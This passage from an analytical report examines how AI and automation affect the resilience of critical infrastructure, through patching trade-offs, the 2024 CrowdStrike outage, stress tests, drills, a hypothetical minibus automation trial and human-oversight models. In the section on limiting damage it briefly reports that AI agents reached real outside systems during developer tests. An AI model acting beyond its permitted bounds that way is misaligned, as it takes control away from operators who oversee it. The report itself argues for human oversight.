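More outages from faulty fixes would not prove that operators had become careless. Suppose, in an invented example, that installing a fix untested causes an average loss of $100,000, and that testing steadily reduces this. Each day of testing also leaves the flaw open to attackers, at an average cost of h. In thousands of dollars, the total expected loss after t days of testing is:

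$$L(t) = ht + 100e^{-t/\tau}$$

The constant τ measures how slowly testing finds problems. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best testing time, t = τ ln(100/(hτ)). At that time, the expected loss from faulty fixes is hτ.

| | Best testing time | Loss from attacks | Loss from faulty fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attackers (h = 1, τ = 2) | 7.8 days | $7,800 | $2,000 |
| Fast attackers (h = 10, τ = 2) | 3.2 days | $32,000 | $20,000 |
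| Fast attackers, faster testing (h = 10, τ = 0.5) | 1.5 days | $15,000 | $5,000 |

When attackers become ten times as dangerous, an operator loses ten times as much to faulty fixes, even if it makes the best possible choice. Continuing to test for 7.8 days would avoid most of those faults but raise the total loss from about $52,000 to $80,000. In Forlini's report, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance similarly compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Steinhauer hopes the number of flaws will peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems.

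Operators' change records could settle much of the dispute. For each outage, they would show whether it began soon after a security fix, whether AI had found the flaw, and whether staff had shortened their usual tests. If the argument is right, the number of fixes across an industry should rise, or a larger share of them should cause trouble, or both. Outages should also be most common in heavily patched systems. If systems with no recent changes failed just as often, that would count against the argument. US banks must notify their regulators of serious computer incidents within 36 hours, so regulators could start with those notifications and ask for the related change records.

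In Kitson's article, Kalle Lyytinen of Case Western Reserve University describes a slower-developing problem. Companies are cutting the staff who maintain their systems and replacing some of them with AI, and fewer people understand how the code fits together. If Lyytinen is right, repairs will take longer even after the rush of patches ends.

### One faulty file in July 2024

The failures of November 2026 had several causes, but on 19 July 2024 one faulty file from one supplier crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The supplier, CrowdStrike, sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent small files describing new kinds of attack. One of these files made the software look for a 21st item of data when the program supplied only 20. The software then read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows.

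CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that were already crashing at every startup. Staff generally had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file, often after finding an encryption key. At 15 minutes per machine, 100 technicians would have needed 100 hours to repair 40,000 machines.

The outage affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main US rivals recovered sooner from the same fault. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, which blamed Delta's own systems and response. CrowdStrike clearly caused the initial failure, but the difference between airlines suggests that a customer's own arrangements affect how long recovery takes.

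CrowdStrike had released new versions of its main program in stages and let customers stay a version behind, but neither protection covered the small files, which went to everyone at once. Knight Capital's problems arose because one server missed an update, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had problems because an update reached every machine.

### Surveys of dependence

In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms about AI, and 118 replied. Three-quarters already used AI, and a third of their uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The three suppliers that firms named most often made up 73% of those named for cloud computing, 44% for AI models and 33% for data. The figure for models was 18% in 2022.

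These percentages count how often firms named a supplier, so they don't show how much essential work depends on it. Firms rated only 16% of their AI uses as highly important to the business. The survey could miss shared dependence further down the supply chain, for instance if two model companies rent the same data centre. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The sample is small for a sector with tens of thousands of regulated firms, and the answers are two years old.

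For utilities and transport, the closest equivalent surveys cover security, not reliance on AI. In 2025 the SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed more than 330 people who work with industrial control systems. About one in five reported a security incident at their organisation in the past year, and about half of those incidents began with unauthorised outside access. People who answer a security company's survey are probably more interested in security than most, so the results may not represent the typical water company or railway.

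The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey is broader, covering 2,180 businesses in 2025. Only 14% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 7% had reviewed those from their wider supply chain. Most of these businesses are small and run nothing critical, but larger services also buy from small businesses.

Concentration has benefits that these surveys don't measure. A large cloud company can afford better security staff and more spare data centres than a bank or a small water utility. Moving to a large cloud company may therefore make each customer's failures rarer but simultaneous failures more likely. Beale and colleagues found the same trade-off when banks diversify in the same way.

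### Practices that limit the damage

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies from several other countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and railway signals. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check that each use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. They also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment.

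If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of machines and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The remaining machines would have gone without the new protection for those two hours, which matters little unless an attack is already under way. But staging an update this way works only if the fault appears early and its effects don't spread beyond the first machines. Microsoft's defect lay dormant for about four months. In the air traffic case, a single installation was enough to disrupt most of the country's control centres, so the first stage would have caused the same disruption as a full release.

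The second kind of failure calls for containment. After the ground stop, the FAA disabled the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones. Limiting how many messages one site can send would work on the same principle.

Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment, which includes limiting the permissions of software that can take actions. For example, an AI system might read a pump's sensors and recommend a setting, while only an operator can change it. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents had reached real outside systems during tests, so operators should not rely on instructions alone to keep an agent within bounds.

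Keeping control systems off the internet removes the easiest way for attackers to get in. In November 2023 attackers took over an internet-connected controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched the affected station to manual operation, and customers still had water. AI makes this separation harder because many models run in a supplier's cloud. The CISA guidance suggests sending the necessary data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. An isolated system also has a smaller h in the formula above, so its operator can test fixes for longer. However, an engineer may have to travel to the site for a repair that could otherwise be done remotely.

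If these protections fail, operators have to fall back on manual control. In December 2015 attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had staff who could use them. The CISA guidance warns that reliance on AI can erode such skills, and advises operators to maintain them and plan for AI failures.

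### AI that defends and repairs

AI can also help operators find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The best public test is a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which ended in August 2025. Teams built automated systems to find and fix flaws that the organisers had planted in large open-source programs. In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and correctly fixed 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a fix, and each task cost about $152 on average. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. These results predate the strongest current models, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

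Evidence from companies is even more favourable but harder to interpret. In IBM's 2025 study of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, those that used AI and automation extensively in security found and contained a breach 80 days sooner on average. IBM sells such tools. Organisations that can afford them probably also have better security teams, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the teams.

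For a bank or a railway, writing a fix is often easier than making sure it doesn't break other systems. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems it affects. DARPA's contest tested whether a fix removed the flaw and left one program working, which is much easier than keeping fifty connected programs working. AI would help most if it could also map those connections and run the tests faster. In the last row of the patching table, faster testing cuts the loss from faulty fixes by three-quarters, with attackers' speed unchanged.

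## Drills, stress tests and comparisons that could answer the question

Without waiting for a disaster, operators can find out how a service fails by causing a small failure on purpose, rehearsing a large one, or comparing two services that meet the same shock. Each method tends to leave out whatever would be too dangerous or too expensive to include.

### Breaking software on purpose

Netflix streams video from thousands of rented computers, and some of them are always failing. Around 2010 its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off machines at random during working hours, when staff are there to deal with the consequences. The company later developed this into a method called chaos engineering:

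1. Engineers pick a measure of normal service. Netflix uses the number of videos that viewers start each second.
2. They predict that it will stay normal despite a particular fault, such as losing the software that remembers where each viewer stopped.
3. They cause the fault for a small group of users and compare them with a similar group.
4. They end the experiment early if the two groups start to differ much.

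The comparison group makes this better evidence than an ordinary drill, because a change in viewing caused by the time of day or a popular new series affects both groups.

Fault injection tests only the faults that somebody thought to inject. By Christmas Eve 2012, Netflix had used Chaos Monkey for about two years to practise losing single machines, but it had not practised losing something that a whole region depended on. That day, Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, failed in one region, and many Netflix viewers lost service for hours. Netflix then spread its service across several regions and began to rehearse moving every viewer out of one of them. When a database fault hit the same Amazon region in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption. The rehearsals probably helped, but so did the redesign, and the two faults were different.

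A transport operator or a bank can follow most of these steps. The third is hard because nobody should deliberately expose 1% of ambulance callers to a faulty dispatch system. Engineers can instead run a copy of the system on real calls, without acting on its decisions, and break that copy. This is much safer, but it doesn't test how staff would cope.

### Stress tests of a whole financial system

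A stress test can include those staff by asking them what they would do. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to a ten-day market shock. In the scenario, yields on UK government bonds rose by 1.15 percentage points, riskier assets fell in price, and a hedge fund defaulted.

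Firms other than banks would have had to meet about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for extra collateral on positions that have lost value. Many of them expected to raise cash by borrowing more from banks against their government bonds. The banks said they would generally not lend more at the start of the shock, and in some cases might not renew existing loans. Each firm's plan could look sound until it was compared with the others. The government bond market coped, though further sales would soon have used up the banks' willingness to buy. In the corporate bond market, sellers would have overwhelmed buyers. The Bank then ran a second round, in which firms could revise their plans in light of the first.

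The results depend heavily on firms' starting positions. The exercise used those from 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the market for loans backed by government bonds, but during 2024 they became large borrowers. Firms also reported what they expected to do day by day, so the exercise could miss a crash as short as the 36-minute one in 2010.

This matters more as firms hand decisions to AI, because a manager may not know what an AI trader would do in a panic. A future exercise could run the firms' models through the scenario instead of asking staff to predict what they would do. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes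 a second system-wide exercise, in which 46 participants face a hypothetical five-year recession. The Bank will report the results in 2027.

Other tests simulate system failures instead of falling prices. The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test simulated an attack that affected the settlement of transactions, and Financial Institutions News reports that some participants had not tested all the workarounds available to them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) explains why this gap is worrying: services for large payments between institutions are so specialised that customers may be unable to switch to another provider. The next test, described in the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, covers the loss of a cloud provider, and its findings are due in summer 2027. It is probably the closest thing finance has to a public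 test of common-cause failure, although taking part is voluntary.

### Limits on disruption and attacks on live systems

A stress test needs a pass mark. UK rules require each bank to set one, called an impact tolerance, for its important services. The PRA Rulebook defines it as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption", measured by a length of time and any other relevant metrics. The Financial Conduct Authority's definition, quoted in Forvis Mazars' *Operational resilience*, sets the limit at the point where further disruption could cause "intolerable harm" to customers or endanger the financial system. Firms must show that they can stay within the limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

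Such a limit identifies long failures that a yearly average can hide. Under a four-hour limit, service A's two-hour failures would pass and service B's 20-hour failure would not, even though the two invented services have equal average losses. The limit applies equally to software and people, so a regulator doesn't have to decide in advance which is safer.

But firms set their own tolerances and largely choose the scenarios, so a firm that leaves out the loss of its AI supplier can pass without a plan for it. Firms can also stay within their own tolerances while the country as a whole suffers serious disruption. If ten banks had outages on the same day, each could stay within a 24-hour tolerance and most customers could still be left without payments. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has a tolerance for the whole system for this reason, but participants in the 2024 test did not fully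 understand that tolerance.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that regulators select to undergo a test attack, normally every three years. The testers study how real attackers would approach the firm, then spend at least 12 weeks trying to break into its live systems. Only a small control team at the firm knows about the test, so the defenders respond as they would to a real intruder.

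Authorities keep the results for individual firms confidential. A similar UK scheme publishes general findings, and American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports weak patching and weak control over who can log in. The institutions tested are large and closely regulated, so smaller operators may well do worse.

An attack test shows whether somebody can get in, but may reveal little about how much service the firm would lose afterwards. A cyber stress test assumes that the defences have failed and examines the recovery, according to a Bank for International Settlements paper. An operator needs both tests. A clean result from an attack test also goes out of date as attackers improve, and AI has made this happen sooner.

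### Emergency exercises

On 23 April 2023 the UK government sent a test alert to mobile phones across the country. About 80% of compatible phones received it, and many customers of one network, Three, did not. Calculating the system's theoretical reach would not have revealed these failures. But the test took place at 3 pm on a Sunday after weeks of publicity, so it is weak evidence of whether an unexpected alert would wake people in the middle of the night and get them to leave.

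Few results from exercises of this kind have been published for driverless fleets. Companies train police and fire crews to deal with a stopped robotaxi, but training that helps with one car doesn't show what would happen if 60 were in the way. According to Smith, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended emergency planning for automated transport in late 2024, including a study of how evacuations would work if fewer people could drive. The department has since disbanded the committee.

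San Francisco's staff had trouble reaching Waymo during the December blackout. A city could test for this problem cheaply by telephoning each robotaxi company at a random hour, reporting 50 imaginary stopped cars and timing the response. In a fuller exercise, the company would send real crews to a dozen cars parked around the city. Exercises with AI dispatch or damage-mapping tools should include an hour in which the tools fail or give wrong answers. Otherwise the exercises test only whether crews can use the tools, a skill they will also learn in ordinary work.

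### When one shock hits both kinds of service

Some events allow a comparison without an experiment because they affect automated and human-run services at the same time. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019), Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared US lenders that had automated much of their work with traditional ones when falling interest rates brought in a surge of applications. A doubling of applications added 13.5 days to processing times at traditional lenders and 7.5 days at automated ones. The automated lenders' loans did not default more often. This is good evidence that automation can handle extra demand with less delay than people can. The study covers busy months in which the software worked, so it can't show what happens when the software stops.

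The Spanish blackout of 28 April 2025 could provide a test of the other kind. Barcelona's metro has both driverless lines and lines with drivers, and all of them lost power. Researchers could compare how long passengers on each type of line waited to get out of a stopped train. They would have to control for at least four differences:

- **Equipment.** Driverless lines are often newer, with better batteries, doors and lighting.
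- **Location.** A deep tunnel takes longer to evacuate than a shallow one, whoever drives the train.
- **Exposure.** Power may fail or return at different times, and one line may have more trains between stations when it does.
- **Staff.** A line without drivers may have more people at its stations, who are part of the automated service and belong in the comparison.

The usual approach is to subtract each service's normal performance from its performance during the disruption, then compare the changes. For example, evacuating a train might normally take 20 minutes on one line and 30 on another. If those times rise to 60 and 50 in the blackout, the first line got worse by 40 minutes and the second by 20. This method removes lasting differences between the lines, but not differences that matter only in a blackout, such as old batteries on one line.

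Robotaxis and human-driven taxis are also hard to compare because they share the streets. A stalled robotaxi delays the taxi behind it, which makes the human-driven service look worse than it would on its own, so the comparison understates the harm from automation. Comparing whole districts instead of individual vehicles reduces this error.

### A study for one city

A planned trial can avoid most of these problems. In an invented city, an operator runs on-demand minibuses in 12 districts, each with 50 vehicles and about 400 trips an hour. It wants to replace its drivers with driverless vehicles and most of its dispatchers with an AI system.

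The operator groups the districts into six pairs with similar streets, passengers and traffic, then tosses a coin to decide which district in each pair automates now. The other keeps its drivers and dispatchers until the study ends and serves as the baseline. Both use vehicles of the same age. Old records would be a weaker baseline, because traffic and passengers change from year to year. The operator should guarantee the drivers' jobs for the length of the study, or the best drivers may leave and make the human-run service look worse than it was.

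A trip counts as completed if the passenger arrives within 15 minutes of the promised time. Normal service is the average number of completed trips for the same weekday and hour over the previous eight weeks, and the loss is the area between the normal and actual curves over time. Hospital trips are counted separately so that a good overall average can't hide them. Harms are also counted separately: minutes for which vehicles block a lane, delays to ambulances and buses, injuries, and passengers stuck in a vehicle for over half an hour.

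**Dispatch off.** The operator switches off the AI dispatcher for four hours on a working day without telling the staff on duty, who have to assign vehicles by hand. In the partner district it switches off the ordinary scheduling software. The two disruptions can't be identical, because the human-run district has no AI to lose, but each takes away the system that does most of the planning. The results for one pair might look like this:

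| Trips completed | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Full-service hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run, first test | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Automated, first test | 100 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 1.75 |
| Human-run, six months later | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Automated, six months later | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 2.5 |

Suppose the automated district catches up after two hours in the first test, but never catches up in a second test six months later. That would suggest its staff have lost skill. The first test also gave them practice, which could hide some of the loss, so the second should include staff who missed the first. It should also record who has left, because the service loses skill when good dispatchers resign, even if those who stay are as skilled as before.

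**Network cut.** On another day, the operator disconnects the driverless vehicles in one district from the mobile network for 20 minutes, and drivers in the partner district lose their radios and tablets. The operator starts with five vehicles, then 15, and disconnects all 50 only if the earlier stages go well. Observers record where each vehicle ends up.

**Too few assistants.** The six automated districts share 15 remote assistants for their 300 vehicles. Creating hundreds of real emergencies would be dangerous, so the operator instead asks assistants to step into the next room, a few at a time. If each vehicle asks two questions per hour of driving and each answer takes a minute, ten assistants can barely keep up. With eight, the formula from the San Francisco example gives 240 vehicles driving and 60 stopped, with waits of over six minutes. The test should therefore end and the assistants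 return as soon as ten vehicles have waited two minutes. If the queue starts to grow at ten assistants, the full team of 15 can handle about one and a half times the normal number of questions, or less if the questions in a real emergency are harder.

### Deciding in advance what counts

The operator should publish its criteria before the first test, because almost any set of results will contain something to support either side. For example:

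| Test | Counts for resilience | Counts for fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch off | Automated district loses less service in all six pairs | It loses more in all six |
| Network cut | At most 2 of 50 vehicles stop in a traffic lane | More than 10 do |
| Too few helpers | Waits stay short with ten assistants | A queue forms with 13 |
| Dispatch off, six months later | Loss grows by under 10% | Loss grows by over 25%, with no such change in the partner districts |

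Any result in between is inconclusive. The invented results above would count as evidence of fragility in the last row, because the loss grew by 43%, and in the first row if the other five pairs agreed.

Six pairs are very few, even if all six must agree. If automation made no difference, one side would still win all six about 3% of the time by luck (2 × ½⁶), and at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The study could also easily miss a real effect. If automation made things worse in 80% of such pairs, it would lose all six only 26% of the time. Repeating the tests on other days would make each pair's result more precise, but it would not add pairs. All the automated districts also run the same software, so a new version could need a new study.

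The tests also measure how bad a failure is, not how often one happens. Suppose the scheduling software in a human-run district fails six times a year and the district loses one full-service hour each time, while the AI dispatcher in an automated district fails twice a year and that district loses 2.5 hours each time. The automated district then loses less over the year (5 hours compared with 6), even though it did worse in every drill. The operator needs its ordinary records to find out how often each system fails.

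If all six pairs had losses like those in the table, the two rounds of dispatch tests would lose 15,000 passenger trips. The city's minibuses carry 72,000 passengers in a 15-hour service day, so this is only about a fifth of one day's service. Standby crews, refunds and staff time would be additional costs.

The ethical problem is that passengers haven't agreed to take part. The operator can announce the month of the tests but not the dates, keep taxis ready for stranded passengers, and let any employee stop a test. As in the EU's attack tests, a small group has to know the timing, and here it has to include the ambulance and fire services. An outside board should approve the plan. Managers should not punish staff for poor results, or staff will find ways to learn the dates.

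Announcing even the month of a test may change the result. Another Bank for International Settlements paper uses the announcement of the European Central Bank's 2024 cyber stress test to study whether an approaching test changes how much banks invest in cyber resilience. If banks invest more, customers benefit, but the test scores would overstate how ready the banks were before the announcement.

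No city could ethically stage the worst case, in which an earthquake puts the dispatcher, the network and half the assistants out of action at once. A simulator can combine these failures, using the waiting times and stopping places measured on the street. The results would be less certain than those of a drill, but still better than assuming that the three failures won't happen together.

### Proposals for keeping people in control

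Pendleton and colleagues propose building resilience into AI for critical infrastructure now, before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities started connecting their systems to the internet, and point out that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think the current investment boom can pay for these measures, but only for a limited time. Their proposals address both governments and companies, and draw on established ways of reducing the risks of new technology.

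The argument about timing is convincing for things that are hard to add later, such as manual valves, spare cables or a contract that lets a customer change suppliers. It is weaker for detailed rules about staff or software, which may not fit next year's systems. A limit on disruption would stay useful longer than a rule that fixes the number of assistants per vehicle.

Sharma and Pursiainen propose "bounded autonomy", in which the freedom of an AI system depends on the task and on how much harm a mistake could do. They distinguish four arrangements:

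| Arrangement | What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing routinely; designers build in limits and fallbacks | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action first | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and the point at which to escalate | Crises and disaster recovery |

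For transport, they recommend supervision on ordinary days and approval or command in emergencies. A service may have to switch between arrangements or use several at once.

San Francisco's blackout shows a difficulty with this, because Waymo's confirmation checks came close to having a human in the loop. Requiring more approvals in an emergency adds work when people have least time for it. Human command scales much better, because one decision to withdraw the fleet covers every car. Sharma and Pursiainen list response time and mental load as considerations, and warn that a stream of AI alerts can overload operators. But they base their argument on standards and earlier research, not on a trial of how well a control room switches between arrangements under pressure. The test with too few helpers would provide some of that evidence.

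Some people who work on AI safety want stronger proof that an operator's staff can manage without AI before the operator relies on it. One proposed test is whether the institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. The operator would have to name the conditions that trigger a switch to manual work and who can order it, then measure how long staff take to get the service under control. After a failure, the AI would at first only give advice, which people would compare with their own decisions while they continued to run the service.

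This proposal is useful because it turns the claim that "a human can take over" into a test that an operator can fail. But the 72-hour figure is arbitrary. A railway might need to last a week after an earthquake, while a bank's customers could be in trouble after one day. It would be better to base the length of the test on each service's own limit on disruption. Operators should also repeat the test after deployment, because skills fade and the people who passed it leave.

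### When people can't be the backup

The obvious objection is cost. To keep a driver available for each of its 300 driverless minibuses over three shifts, the hypothetical operator would need about 900 drivers. At $60,000 each, they would cost $54 million a year, which would probably cancel the savings from automation. For other services, such as screening every card payment in a country, no amount of money would provide enough human backup.

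But a fallback could be limited to urgent trips. If a fifth of trips are urgent, 180 drivers could cover them for about $11 million a year, or less if the drivers usually did other jobs, such as inspecting vehicles or working as remote assistants. The operator would need to be able to identify the urgent trips while its main system is down.

Where people can't do even the urgent part, a second automated system can take over, provided it shares as little as possible with the first. It can be very crude. If a bank's fraud model fails, a fixed rule could approve card payments under $50 and refuse the rest. Customers could still buy food, though the bank would lose some money to fraud. Breeden raises more ambitious possibilities for banks, including keeping completely separate backup systems, rebuilding core systems quickly from bare machines, and having one bank take over another's basic functions,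 as in a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022.

Operators can test automated backups often, which is a big practical advantage. An operator that switched to its backup every night for 300 nights without a failure could be fairly confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of such switches fail. Two staff drills a year would take 150 years to provide as many trials. But those would be 300 ordinary nights, and a backup that shares a hidden weakness with the main system could pass every test. To look for shared weaknesses, engineers can run both systems on the same difficult past cases and count how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did with their 27 programs.

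Even then, the operator needs a few well-trained people with the authority to stop both systems, which almost any operator can afford.

### What operators would have to disclose

Outsiders can't make any of these comparisons without records that operators mostly keep to themselves. The minimum would be:

- the start, end and place of every interruption, how many users it affected, and which interruptions had the same cause
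- harm to others, including blocked lanes and delayed emergency vehicles
- the number of people on duty who can help or take over, and how much work each can do per hour
- the software version in use and any recent changes
- the suppliers of cloud services, models, data and communications for both the main system and its backup
- the results of every drill, including failed and abandoned ones, with the share of current staff who took part
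- the same records for the human-run service, for at least a year before automation replaces it

The last item is the most urgent, because nobody can collect it afterwards. For individual incidents, Smith also wants Waymo to explain what it doesn't yet know, how it will prevent similar failures, and when it has made the changes.

Companies can reasonably object that publishing staffing figures could help competitors and that publishing a list of suppliers and weak points could help attackers. Regulators could collect the sensitive items in confidence, give approved researchers access, and publish totals after a delay of perhaps six months. That would protect most secrets, but the delay should not apply to a weakness that other operators share, since they would need to know at once.
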